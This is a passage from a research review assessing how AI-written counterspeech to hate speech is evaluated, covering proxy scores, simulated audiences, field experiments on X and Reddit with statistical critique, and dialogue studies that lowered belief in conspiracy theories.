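Random guessing would get about 10 or 11 pairs right. Seven versions are too few to show that the indicators are systematically backwards, but a developer relying on them would have rejected the two versions people liked best.

### Forecasting the sender's reaction

Researchers can try to predict what a hateful commenter does after a reply, instead of scoring the reply's quality. Song and colleagues collected 5,723 pairs of a hateful Reddit comment and a counterspeech reply, and recorded whether the hateful commenter returned to the conversation. In 33% of cases the commenter did not return, in 20% they returned with another hateful comment, and in 47% they returned without one.

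These percentages don't show how often counterspeech works. Song and colleagues left out every reply that drew no further comments, which removed about 70% of the replies. The data therefore exclude cases where the sender read the reply, reconsidered and stopped posting, and nobody else joined in. A "non-hateful" return can also be a poor result, because the sender might repeat the same prejudice in politer words or write a borderline insult that one of the classifiers missed.

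Replies that came before a hateful return contained more aggressive language, and replies that came before a non-hateful return contained more words associated with respect. This does not show that respectful replies calm people down, because nobody assigned the replies at random. People may write more aggressively to senders who are already more hostile.

The researchers then trained classifiers to predict which of the three reactions would follow. They scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of real cases identified. Always guessing the most common reaction scored 0.31, while the best classifier, given both the hateful comment and the reply, scored 0.77.

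However, the same kind of classifier scored 0.73 when given only the hateful comment, so most of its success did not depend on the reply. It could predict that a vicious comment would lead to another, whatever anyone wrote in between. That could help a volunteer decide which arguments to stay out of. But choosing between two possible replies requires knowing how the reaction would differ between them, and a good overall F1 doesn't show that the classifier can predict this.

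Song and colleagues also asked a small version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters and no special training, to forecast reactions. It did little better than always guessing the most common reaction. This is weak evidence about today's much larger models.

### Writing replies to please a forecast

Hong and colleagues used similar forecasts to steer the writing itself. One of their targets was a civil conversation after the reply, using a measure of incivility that Yu, Blanco and Hong (2023), in *Hate Cannot Drive out Hate*, had introduced. The version that Hong and colleagues used is:

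incivility = 0.8 × U − 0.2 × C

The researchers calculate U by taking the square root of each person's number of uncivil comments and adding up the results. C is the same sum for civil comments. Because of the square root, comments from many people count for more than the same number from one person. For example, nine uncivil comments give U = 3 if one person wrote them all and U = 9 if nine people wrote one each.

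The team trained a classifier on real Reddit conversations to predict whether a reply would lead to low, medium or high incivility. They then tried several ways to get Llama 2 to write replies with better predicted outcomes. In one, they asked for a reply that would keep the conversation civil, generated ten drafts, and used the classifier to pick one. In another, they trained the model with reinforcement learning, giving higher rewards for replies with better predictions. They also trained a version on expert-written replies, without using the predictions.

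Two graduate assistants then judged 50 replies from each of these methods, without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Replies the classifier predicted would lead to low incivility | Replies the assistants judged likely to be effective |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier picks from ten drafts | 86% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 72% |
| Training on expert-written replies | 23% | 80% |

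The two rankings are exactly opposite. One reason is that Hong and colleagues used the same classifier to choose or reward replies and then to evaluate them. The classifier makes mistakes, and picking the highest-scoring of ten drafts favours those it overrates. Many of the chosen replies looked like essays or letters, and some were invented conversations between several people. These are unsuitable as replies to a hateful comment, but the classifier was trained on ordinary Reddit replies, which probably included few texts like them.

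The human judgments aren't a reliable standard either. Only two assistants judged the replies, and they initially agreed on effectiveness for 64% of them. Hong and colleagues didn't post any of the replies because they thought doing so would be difficult and arguably unethical, so we can't tell from the study whether the classifier or the assistants were more accurate.

### Simulated audiences

A newer approach uses language models to simulate readers. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues, September 2026) simulated 18 readers, each modelled on a real X user who posted pro-Russian messages about the war in Ukraine. Each prompt included a summary of the user's posts and ten examples.

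The simulated readers scored each counterspeech message from 0 to 100 for persuasiveness, emotional engagement and how likely people would be to share it. They also listed its good and bad points. Another model used this feedback to revise the writing model's instructions, and the cycle repeated up to 25 times. The simulated readers then rated how persuasive they found the pro-Russian claims themselves. Claims averaged 91 out of 100 on their own, 57 with an ordinary AI-written reply and 50 with a refined one.

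In the simulation, a single message removed more than a third of a claim's persuasive force among its committed supporters, which would be a very large effect if real partisans reacted the same way. But the prompt told the simulated readers to consider the additional arguments when they scored the claim, and a real user can ignore them. Kronfeld and colleagues also tested whether the simulations resembled the users, with 86% accuracy on a task that involved matching texts to their authors. This is evidence that the models imitated how these people write, but not that they could predict what would change these people's minds.

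The researchers also checked the scores against human judgement, first by having two evaluators compare 360 pairs of replies. The evaluators tended to agree with the simulated readers only on persuasiveness, and only when the difference in scores was large. Many high-scoring replies had grammatical errors, incoherent metaphors or misplaced emojis.

The team then added instructions to write naturally and ran a second test. This time the same two evaluators preferred the refined reply to an unrefined one in more than 80% of comparisons. Kronfeld and colleagues take this as confirmation that the simulated feedback improved the replies. But only the refined replies had the instructions on natural writing, so the evaluators may have preferred them for their better English. A fairer test would give both versions those instructions. Neither evaluator belonged to the pro-Russian audience, and the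 team posted nothing on X.

### When can a proxy measure be trusted?

All these scores are proxies for an outcome that researchers care about, such as a deleted post or less hate speech the following month. A proxy is useful for choosing replies only if it ranks them in the same order as the outcome does, and if changing the proxy changes the outcome.

A proxy such as politeness can predict better outcomes even if increasing it doesn't improve them. Suppose people reply politely to mildly prejudiced posts and furiously to vicious ones, and people who write mild posts calm down more easily. Polite replies would then have better outcomes in the data. But a developer who made every reply more polite might see no improvement, because the difference came from the people who wrote the posts.

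Researchers can check both conditions by randomly assigning replies with different scores to hateful posts and comparing how the senders respond. In an invented example, a team posts low-, medium- and high-scoring replies under 1,000 hateful posts each, and the senders delete 5%, 7% and 9% of the posts, respectively. If the team varied only the quality that the score is supposed to measure, this is good evidence that raising the score increases deletions, at least on that platform.

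The team would also need a control group that got no reply, because even a score that ranks replies accurately against each other cannot show whether any of them made behaviour worse than not replying.

None of the studies in this section ran such an experiment.

| Proxy measure | What researchers checked it against | Checked against live data? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic indicators | Crowdworkers' ratings (Cima and colleagues) | No |
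| Human ratings | Other human raters | No |
| Language models as judges | Experts' scores (Alali and colleagues) | No |
| Reaction forecasts | Recorded reactions on Reddit (Song and colleagues) | Partly: the reactions were real, but nobody assigned the replies at random |
| Forecasts used to write replies | Two assistants' ratings (Hong and colleagues) | Only the forecasts, not the replies written with them |
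| Simulated audiences | Two evaluators' preferences (Kronfeld and colleagues) | No |

There is reason to doubt that human ratings predict a reply's effects. Crowdworkers in the experiments by Cima and colleagues preferred the best contextualised replies to the baseline, but in the Twitter experiment reported in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, contextualised replies did worse than generic ones. The two studies used different models, platforms and comparison messages, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest it is risky to choose a reply for live use because raters liked it.

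### What practitioners look at before they reply

A score based only on a reply's text leaves out much of what experienced counterspeakers consider. Dinkar and colleagues held focus groups with five organisations that work against online gender-based violence, and asked how they would respond to real examples. Before discussing the wording, participants wanted to know when the post had appeared, how many people had seen it, how many followers the sender had and whether the sender knew the target. Replying to an old post that nobody is reading can bring it new attention, so it is sometimes better not to reply.

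The same words could also call for different replies, depending on who sent them. Some participants would use sarcasm against a sender with a large following but be gentler with a young person who might be drifting towards extremism. One organisation suggested writing a single reply that shuts down the sender, supports the target and informs bystanders. Some charities have strict rules against engaging with the sender.

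Dinkar and colleagues reviewed 74 papers on counterspeech. Nearly half reused existing data, and about two-thirds of those relied on one family of datasets that began in 2019. Around 43% of the papers didn't mention which group the hate speech attacked. They found no dataset for building or testing models that recorded whether a reply was meant for the sender, the target or bystanders. A model trained on such data can learn to write plausible replies, but it gets no examples of choosing whom to address or when to stay silent.

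Participants also cared about who appears to be speaking. One group, young survivors of gender-based violence, agreed unanimously that AI-written replies should carry a label. They also agreed that the software should not pose as a woman, because people might dismiss the message. Most offline evaluations present the reply without an account name, profile picture or label, so they cannot measure how much these details matter.

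## What happened when AI-written replies were posted under hateful posts?

Two research teams have posted AI-written replies under real hateful posts on X (formerly Twitter) and compared the results with a control group that got no reply. *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in August and September 2023. *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel) tested Meta's Llama 3 70B in June and July 2024.

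The first team concluded that the replies made bystanders less inclined to like hateful tweets. The second concluded that AI-written replies did not improve senders' behaviour and might have made it worse. Both could be right, because the teams measured different groups, but both results are less certain than the papers' abstracts suggest.

| | Podolak and colleagues | Bär and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
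| Model | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
| Hateful posts | Polish tweets about Ukrainian refugees | Posts about many groups, found with English keywords |
| Replying account | One openly declared bot with no followers | Several accounts that looked like ordinary users |
| Number analysed | 1,482 tweets | 2,664 people |
| AI-written replies compared with | No reply | No reply and generic replies |
| Outcomes | Likes and replies per view | Deletion, later hateful posts, toxicity |

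### GPT-4 and the tweets about Ukrainian refugees

Four times a day, the Polish team's software collected new tweets about Ukrainian refugees in Poland. Over four weeks, a classifier trained on 632 hand-labelled tweets flagged 3,143 of the 61,507 tweets as hateful. The software then randomly assigned each flagged tweet to get a reply or no reply.

For each reply, the system searched 23 articles the team had checked and gave GPT-4 the three most relevant. The prompt also included two example replies and instructions to write as a young Polish Twitter user with humanitarian values, in no more than 200 characters. Each reply cost just under five cents. A human reviewer then had 45 minutes to approve or reject it. The account's profile identified it as a bot.

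The main outcome was a ratio that the team called engagement:

engagement = new likes ÷ new views

A tweet that gained 3 likes from 90 new views would score 0.033, or 3.3 likes per 100 views. Dividing by views makes sense because tweets that more people see usually get more likes. The team counted new likes and views from shortly after the reply until six days after the experiment's last reply.

They reported the results for four overlapping sets of tweets, which separate original tweets from those that were themselves replies to someone else.

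| Hateful tweets | Likes per 100 views, no reply | Likes per 100 views, AI reply | p-value (t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at least 10 new views | 3.46 | 2.66 | 0.027 |
| Original, at least 100 new views | 3.65 | 3.37 | 0.279 |
| Reply to another tweet, at least 10 new views | 3.31 | 3.62 | 0.775 |
| Reply to another tweet, at least 100 new views | 3.79 | 3.19 | 0.148 |

The first row shows a fall of 23%, which is the basis for the abstract's claim that the replies reduced engagement by over 20%. None of the other three differences is statistically significant, and one is a rise. Podolak and colleagues suggest that the bot's reply was easy to see under an original tweet with a small audience, but hard to notice among other replies under popular tweets and deep in threads. That's plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the pattern.

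Another explanation is that the ratio is very noisy when a tweet has few views. One like on a tweet with ten views counts as 10 likes per 100 views, about three times the average. Every tweet counts equally in the average, however few people saw it, and about half of the original tweets in the first row gained fewer than 90 views. Among original tweets that gained at least 100 views, where the ratio is steadier, the fall was only 8%.

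The ratio can also fall without anyone withholding a like. Suppose the bot replies to the tweet with 3 likes and 90 views, and the sender and two other people keep coming back to argue. If their visits add 27 views and no likes, engagement drops from 3.3 to 2.6 likes per 100 views, also a fall of 23%. Under original tweets with at least 10 new views, replies from other users rose from 3.2 to 8.1 per 1,000 views, an increase of 158%, which suggests that people did argue.

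Podolak and colleagues recognised that extra views could lower the ratio. They point out that the typical tweet with a bot reply gained slightly fewer views than the typical control tweet, 78 compared with about 88. But the groups differ far more among the more popular tweets. The top quarter of control tweets each gained more than 1,701 views, compared with 606 for the top quarter of tweets with replies. For likes, the figures were 59 and 14. One reply from an account with no followers is unlikely to have had such a large effect on a tweet's audience. It seems more likely that the groups were different to begin with.

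### Tweets that left the experiment after random assignment

Random assignment makes groups comparable only if the researchers keep everyone they assigned, or lose similar cases from each group. The Polish team's human check probably broke this condition. Reviewers rejected 406 of the 1,282 replies that GPT-4 wrote:

| Reason for rejection | Replies |
|---|---|
| The tweet was not hateful | 238 |
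| The reply was on topic but of low quality | 91 |
| The reply was off topic | 43 |
| The reply contained false or unverified claims | 16 |
| The cited article did not support the reply | 15 |
| The reply was controversial | 3 |

Reviewers also removed tweets that weren't hateful from the control group, so the first row isn't necessarily a problem. But the other 168 rejections depended on the quality of the reply, and control tweets had no replies. So about one in six of the hateful tweets assigned to get a reply left the experiment for a reason that couldn't apply to control tweets.

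Rejecting tweets could bias the comparison because GPT-4's replies often went off topic when a tweet contained a video, image or link, which it couldn't examine. Those tweets dropped out of the group with replies, but similar tweets stayed in the control group. Suppose the replies had no effect, plain tweets got 3 likes per 100 views, and the one in six tweets that GPT-4 couldn't handle got 6. The control group would average 3.5 and the group with replies 3.0, which would look like a 14% fall.

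There may have been other losses. Dividing 3,143 tweets at random should put about 1,570 in each group, but GPT-4 wrote only 1,282 replies. The team posted 753 of the 876 replies that remained after the rejections. Only 729 control tweets remained, less than half the expected number, though the reviewers were supposed to remove only those that were not hateful. In the group with replies, they removed just 19% for that reason. Podolak and colleagues don't explain these gaps.

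The researchers could have avoided the problem by having GPT-4 write replies to the control tweets too, reviewing them in the same way, and not posting them. Or they could have compared all the hateful tweets they originally assigned, including those whose reply a reviewer rejected. This would dilute any effect but keep the groups comparable.

In testing, every tweet that the classifier flagged was hateful. In live use, the rejections show that at least 19% of the flagged tweets in the reply group were not, partly because a new dispute over Ukrainian grain had produced complaints unlike anything in the training data. Without reviewers, the system would have publicly rebuked 238 people for hate speech they hadn't written. GPT-4 also sometimes tried to debunk true statements because they were mildly critical of Ukrainians.

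### Two p-values for one result

Podolak and colleagues report two p-values for the 23% fall, 0.027 from a t-test and 0.003 from a bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates how much an average could vary by chance by repeatedly resampling the data. The team drew 10,000 samples from the control tweets and checked how often a sample's average was as low as the average for tweets with replies.

This bootstrap treats the second average as exact, although it too is uncertain because it comes from a limited number of tweets. If both averages are equally uncertain, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance difference) is √2, or about 1.41, times the bootstrap's estimate. The bootstrap's p-value of 0.003 means that the difference was 2.75 times the estimated standard error. Dividing 2.75 by 1.41 gives 1.94, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.026. This nearly matches the t-test's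 result, so the bootstrap's smaller p-value adds no evidence.

The same arithmetic shows that the t-test was one-sided, so it counted only a drop in engagement as evidence of an effect. A one-sided test suits a question where a change in the other direction would not matter, but it would matter a great deal if replies made hateful tweets more popular. The more usual two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.054, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold, before correcting for the fact that four sets of tweets were tested.

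The evidence that the bot provoked more replies is stronger (p = 0.0012 for original tweets with at least 10 new views), though the uneven screening affects this comparison too. At least 39% of the bot's replies to these tweets were the first the tweet had received, so the bot may have started discussions that would not otherwise have happened. Podolak and colleagues didn't classify the new replies, which might have defended refugees, attacked them or attacked the bot.

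About half of the bot's replies linked to an article. Under original tweets, replies with links drew more answers from other users than replies without them, but likes per view were similar. The team didn't assign links at random, so tweets on some subjects may have attracted both links and arguments.

The experiment did not measure whether the senders deleted their tweets or posted less hate speech afterwards.

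### Llama 3 against prewritten replies

Bär and colleagues addressed that question with a stronger design. They preregistered the experiment, assigned people instead of tweets to conditions, and compared AI-written replies with both generic replies and no reply.

The researchers searched X for ethnic slurs and for words such as "muslim", "nazi" and "parasite", then checked the results by hand. They kept only original posts by people who had posted at least five times in the previous week, and excluded likely bots. Of the 2,778 people they assigned at random, 99 dropped out of the analysis because X suspended them or they changed their privacy settings. Another 15 opted out when the researchers told them about the experiment afterwards.

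Apart from the control group, there were four groups. Two got generic replies, which the team based on messages from the 2021 experiment by Hangartner and colleagues. One group's replies appealed to empathy and the other's warned of consequences. Each message had five versions, so that the accounts wouldn't seem to repeat themselves.

The other two groups got replies that Llama 3 wrote for their particular post, again with either empathy or a warning. The researchers prompted the model to consider why the post was harmful, its context, and how the targets would feel or what consequences the sender might face. They then had it write two or three short sentences, 30 to 40 words in total, without confrontational language. They checked every reply before posting it. All the replies came from accounts that were at least three months old, had unisex English names, and also posted about things like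 sunsets. Unlike the Polish bot, these accounts did not reveal that they were posting AI-written text.

The replies were only lightly tailored, because the model had only the text of the post, not the earlier conversation or the sender's other posts. Some of the posts were also doubtful examples of hate speech. The paper's examples include "JOE BIDEN IS A NAZI" and a post calling the investor Bill Ackman a parasite. Both are abusive, but each attacks an individual without mentioning his religion, ethnicity or any other group identity. Llama 3 answered the Biden post with a short lecture on evidence and respect for the victims of the Nazis.

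Two weeks after the reply, the researchers checked whether each sender had deleted the original post. They also collected up to 100 of the sender's most recent posts from those two weeks. A classifier counted the hateful ones, and Perspective API scored the toxicity of all of them. The researchers compared these toxicity scores with those of posts from the two weeks before the reply.

| | No reply | Generic empathy | AI empathy | Generic warning | AI warning |
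|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the post | 7.13% | 3.94% | 3.74% | 7.72% | 5.21% |
| Hateful posts over the next two weeks | 9.07 | 9.20 | 8.18 | 8.04 | 9.16 |
| Change in average toxicity | +3.44% | +2.99% | +9.74% | +1.88% | +4.54% |

For anyone who posted more than 100 times in two weeks, the second row is effectively a percentage, because the researchers counted hateful posts only among the person's last 100. If a reply made someone who had posted 300 times post half as often, but with the same share of hate, the count would not change.

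The last row is also hard to interpret because it shows a relative change. A rise in a sender's average score from 0.05 to 0.10 counts as a 100% increase, but a rise from 0.40 to 0.45 counts as 12.5%. Senders whose posts were barely toxic before the experiment can therefore move the average more than senders whose posts were very toxic.

### Worse than silence, or worse than a generic reply?

The title says that generative AI "may backfire". This could mean that AI-written replies leave senders behaving worse than no reply would, which is the usual sense of "backfire", or only that they do less good than generic replies. A charity deciding whether to reply at all needs to know whether AI-written replies make senders behave worse, and one that already posts generic replies also needs to know whether AI-written ones do less good.

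Bär and colleagues compared the groups with a regression that adjusts for differences between senders, such as their number of followers and how many hateful posts they had written before. One result counts against the AI-written replies, because people who got an AI-written appeal to empathy were 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete their post than people who got no reply (p = 0.0345). Generic appeals to empathy written by people lowered deletion by almost as much, 2.62 points (p = 0.055), so if the effect is real, the appeal to empathy is a more likely cause than the use of AI.

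The comparison with no reply gives no other evidence that AI-written replies did harm. After adjustment, people in both AI groups wrote slightly fewer hateful posts than the control group, but the difference was not significant. Neither group's toxicity differed significantly from the control group's, despite the +9.74% in the table. The AI-written warnings had no significant effect on any of the three outcomes, so they are more accurately described as ineffective than harmful. Only the generic warning significantly reduced hateful posting, by 1.03 posts over two weeks (p = 0.022), or about 11%.

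Most of the evidence for a backfire therefore comes from comparisons with generic replies. People who got an AI-written warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than people who got a generic one (p = 0.032). Toxicity was 2.80 percentage points higher after an AI-written empathetic reply than after a generic one (p = 0.048). That difference was 6.75 points before adjustment. Because adjustment removed more than half of it, the result deserves caution, even in a randomised experiment.

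These comparisons can't show that AI authorship was the problem either, because the AI-written replies also differed in other ways from the generic ones, which people wrote. They were tailored to the post, and their content was different. In the published examples, AI-written warnings usually began by explaining how the language harmed a group and mentioned the sender's reputation only at the end. A blunt warning may work better than an explanation followed by a warning, whoever writes it.

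To separate these possibilities, the researchers would also have needed to test tailored replies written by people and generic replies written by a model. If tailored replies did badly whoever wrote them, tailoring would be the likely cause. Something about how models write would be the more likely cause if AI-written replies did badly whether or not they were tailored.

Before the experiment, the team asked 500 people in an online survey to compare warnings written by people and by Llama 3. Participants were equally likely to recognise either kind as a warning. This was a reasonable check that the model had followed its instructions, but it gave no reason to expect that senders might react differently to the two.

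### Eighteen comparisons

Bär and colleagues made 18 main comparisons. They compared each of the four kinds of reply with no reply on three outcomes (12 comparisons), and AI-written with generic replies for each of the two strategies on the same outcomes (six comparisons). Four of the 18 had a p-value below 0.05.

The simplest way to allow for this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here it gives 0.05 ÷ 18, or about 0.0028. The smallest of the 18 p-values, 0.022 for the generic warning's effect on hateful posts, is almost eight times that threshold. Bonferroni is strict, especially when the tests overlap as much as these do. But none of the 18 results is significant under the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure either, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant.

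Preregistration doesn't solve this problem, because 18 planned tests still give chance 18 opportunities.

If none of the replies had any effect, we would expect about one of the 18 comparisons to have a p-value below 0.05, so four is more than chance would usually produce. Some of these effects may well be real. However, the four results are not independent. Both significant results on hateful posting depend on the low average of 8.04 in the generic-warning group. If that group happened to include more people who would have posted less that fortnight anyway, the generic warning would look effective, and the AI-written warning would look harmful by comparison.

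Bär and colleagues also checked whether the replies had different effects on people who paid for X Premium, whose posts X promotes. After AI-written empathetic replies, Premium users wrote more hateful posts relative to other users (p = 0.012). Their posts were also relatively more toxic after both kinds of empathetic reply. This is worth testing again because paying users reach more people, but the analysis adds at least a dozen comparisons to the 18. In the same analysis, the difference between the AI-written and generic warnings was no longer significant (p = 0.107). That isn't strong evidence against a difference, because this estimate covers only non-subscribers and is less precise.

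### What 533 people per group can show

Most of the 18 results were not significant. Bär and colleagues thought it unlikely that the experiment was too small to detect modest benefits, because it had more participants than the earlier experiments. But sensitivity also depends on the number of people in each group and on how common the outcome is. Dividing 2,664 people among five groups leaves about 533 in each, and few people in any group deleted their post.

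A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group to compare two percentages:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the deletion rates in the two groups, written as proportions. The 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided threshold of p < 0.05. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

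The formula can also work backwards, from the size of an experiment to the smallest effect it can reliably detect. With n = 533, and using the control group's rate of 0.0713 for both groups in the square brackets, the calculation is:

difference = 2.80 × √(2 × 0.0713 × 0.9287 ÷ 533) = 0.044

The experiment could therefore reliably detect only a change of at least about 4.4 percentage points in the deletion rate. That figure uses the same rate for both groups. With different rates, the minimum is about 5.0 points for a rise (from about 7% to 12%) and 3.8 for a fall, because percentages vary less by chance when they are closer to zero.

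That is more than the 3.6 points that Gennaro and colleagues found, which is the best estimate for human-written replies. Bär and colleagues would have needed about 980 people in each group, or 4,900 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.6-point rise, from 7.13% to 10.73%. With 533 per group, their chance was only about 54%.

The measure of hateful posting was not much more sensitive. The reported effect of the generic warning (−1.03 posts, p = 0.022) implies a standard error of about 0.45, so a comparison of this kind could reliably detect only changes of about 1.26 posts (14% of the control group's average) or more. Jahani and colleagues found that their celebrity videos in Nigeria reduced hateful content by 2.5% to 5.5%. The experiment with Llama 3 would almost certainly have missed an effect of that size.

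Low power also makes the significant results less trustworthy. If the groups were roughly equal in size, about 38 people in the control group deleted their post, compared with 20 in the group that got AI-written empathy. The evidence that AI-written empathy backfired is this difference of 18 deletions. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a deletion rate about 0.2 percentage points lower, which would hardly matter, to one about 5.6 points lower.

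The estimate of 2.89 points is also probably too high. Only a difference of about 2.7 points or more could have reached p < 0.05 in this comparison, so if the true effect were 1 point, any significant result would have greatly overestimated it. The same caution applies to the apparent benefit of the generic warning.

The experiment is too small to establish that AI-written replies backfire, but it gives fairly good evidence that these particular replies, on X in 2024, did not increase deletions by as much as the human-written replies, which raised them by 3.6 points. A rough calculation from the deletion rates gives a confidence interval for the AI-written warning from 4.8 points fewer deletions to 1.0 point more. For AI-written empathy, the whole interval is below zero. Neither interval includes a 3.6-point increase.

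Hangartner and colleagues found that empathy increased deletions and that warnings had no clear effect. Bär and colleagues used similar messages as their generic, human-written replies and found almost the reverse. The warning did best, and empathy appeared to reduce deletions. They suggest that X had become more hostile by 2024. Chance could also explain part of the reversal, because few people deleted anything in either experiment. Whatever the cause, results changed even for human-written messages, so it is risky to attribute poor results in 2024 to AI.

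### Tests with newer models

GPT-4 and Llama 3 are several generations old. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a completed randomised test of newer models' public replies to hate speech.

The closest experiment tests replies to propaganda. In *Suppressing the Spread of Pro-Russian Narratives on the War in Ukraine*, Kobayashi, Ben Gal and colleagues describe a system that finds pro-Russian posts in English on X, randomly assigns each one to get an AI-written reply or none, and tracks likes, reposts and views. The experiment was still running when they wrote their summary. The same four researchers published their study of simulated audiences in September 2026 (Kronfeld and colleagues), but reported no live results in it. The measures planned for the live experiment would show how far the posts spread, but not whether the people who posted them changed their behaviour.

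Other recent work leaves the same gap. The Reddit experiment that Hemphill and colleagues published in 2026 used prewritten messages from 2019 and 2020. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) compares several kinds of context, but only by how good the replies seem to readers. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment with AI chatbots, but the chatbots held private conversations with people who had posted toxic comments, instead of answering them in public.

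Meanwhile, people are using newer systems without such tests. *WannaCry Hero Builds AI Bot to Trap Internet Trolls in Endless Arguments* (Tech Times, October 2026) describes a bot built by Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who helped stop the WannaCry cyberattack. The bot automatically argues with people it flags as suspected serial harassers, using a model that Hutchins told to be "calm and annoying". It is meant to keep them busy so that they spend less time harassing people. A long, hostile argument would therefore be a success, although most counterspeech researchers would count it as a failure.

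A newer model would probably fix some of the faults in the Polish experiment. It could examine the images and videos that confused GPT-4 and would probably write fewer poor replies for reviewers to reject. It is less clear that better writing would have changed the results with Llama 3, because Bär and colleagues also tried GPT-4 and found no qualitative difference between the two models' replies.

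## Can a conversation with a model change prejudiced beliefs?

In several experiments, people who talked to a language model for a few minutes became less sure of a prejudiced belief or warmer towards a group they disliked. Measured in standard deviations, the largest of these effects are several times as large as those of public replies, but the conditions in these experiments were much easier. The table compares the experiment with Llama 3 on X with the study that most of this work copies, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024).

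| | Llama 3 replies on X | Conversations with GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| How people came to take part | They posted something the researchers judged hateful | They signed up for a paid survey and gave consent |
| What they read | Two or three sentences | Messages that often ran to hundreds of words, over three rounds |
| Who else could see it | Anyone on X | No other users |
| Who appeared to be writing | An ordinary user | An AI, as the researchers told them |
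| What the researchers measured | Deletions, later hateful posts, toxicity | People's own ratings of their beliefs and intentions |

People paid to take a survey have a reason to read to the end, whereas a person on X can scroll away after the first line. In the first of the two experiments with GPT-4 Turbo, fewer than 2% of participants dropped out. Self-ratings are also open to demand effects, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly.

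### Answering the evidence people give

Each participant in the experiments by Costello and colleagues described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then received the explanation and rating, with instructions to argue the participant out of the theory. After three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes, the participant rated the same sentence again. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

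In two experiments with 2,190 believers, the debunking conversations lowered belief by 16.8 and 12.3 points more than the control conversations did. The effect in the first experiment had not faded when the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and two months. Participants also became more willing to unfollow or ignore accounts that promoted the theory, but the researchers did not check whether they did so.

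The design gives the model much more information than a counterspeech system usually has: why the person holds the belief, how strongly they hold it and how they responded to the last argument. Costello and colleagues suggest that AI-run accounts could reply to people who share conspiracy theories on social media, but they did not test this.

### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Rabb, Levontin and colleagues (2025), in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, applied the same design to conspiracy theories that attack Jews. Many popular conspiracy theories, such as those about the Kennedy assassination, don't attack an ethnic or religious group. In January 2025 the researchers surveyed 2,432 US adults, split roughly equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents. About half (1,224) gave a rating above 50 to at least one of six antisemitic theories,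 such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events.

The researchers randomly assigned these believers to one of three groups:

- The debunking group discussed their theory with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to make the strongest case it could and to concentrate on facts instead of scolding.
- The control group talked to the same model about working from home.
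- A "minimal treatment" group also talked about working from home, and then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

Participants rated their belief and how favourably they saw Jews, both on scales from 0 to 100. The table gives the effect of debunking compared with each of the other groups.

| Effect of the debunking conversation | Compared with control | Compared with the bare warning |
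|---|---|---|
| Belief in the participant's own theory | −13.1 | −9.3 |
| Favourability towards Jews, all participants | +1.0 (not significant) | +0.5 (not significant) |
| Favourability towards Jews, the 266 who started below 50 | +7.3 | +6.1 |

The 13.1-point fall is an effect of 0.64 standard deviations. The difference between the two comparisons implies that the bare warning lowered belief by only about 3.8 points. This matters for counterspeech because a short, disapproving reply on social media is more like that warning than the conversation.

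Rabb and colleagues included the warning mainly to deal with demand effects. It made the purpose of the study obvious without offering counterevidence, so participants who only wanted to please the researchers should have lowered their ratings after reading it too. This argument is good but incomplete, because a person who has just spent several minutes reading rebuttals written for them may feel more pressure to concede something than a person who has read one message.

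Most of the belief remained after the conversation. The debunking group's average rating fell from 82.3 to 67.4 on a scale where 50 means uncertain.

The favourability results need similar care. Roughly four in five of these believers rated Jews at 50 or higher before the conversation, so many people accept an antisemitic theory without reporting any dislike of Jews. Among the 266 who did report dislike, Rabb and colleagues describe the improvement as 25%. That was a gain of 7.3 points, so the group must have started at about 29 and ended well below the midpoint.

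About five weeks later, 896 of the participants answered a follow-up survey. The debunking group's average belief had risen only slightly, to 70.3, but the control group's had fallen without any debunking, which narrowed the difference. Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the original effect survived, both for belief and for favourability among the people who had disliked Jews. Those estimates depend on how well each person's immediate change predicted their later change. In a direct comparison of the randomly assigned groups, belief was still lower in the debunking group, but favourability did not differ significantly. The team attributes the favourability result to the small number of people involved. There is little evidence yet that one conversation lastingly reduces dislike of Jews.

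The conversations changed beliefs least among people who accepted the most antisemitic theories and among those who liked Jews least, though the second group's feelings towards Jews still improved. By contrast, the strongest believers changed most in *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), which tested similar conversations with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. But people who post antisemitic material are probably more like the most antisemitic participants in the study by Rabb and colleagues than its average participant.

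The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported and published the study. Ynetnews' *Brief chat with AI significantly reduces belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* describes the researchers as independent. They also preregistered their main predictions, which limits how much a sponsor's hopes could have influenced the analysis.

### Facts or perspective?

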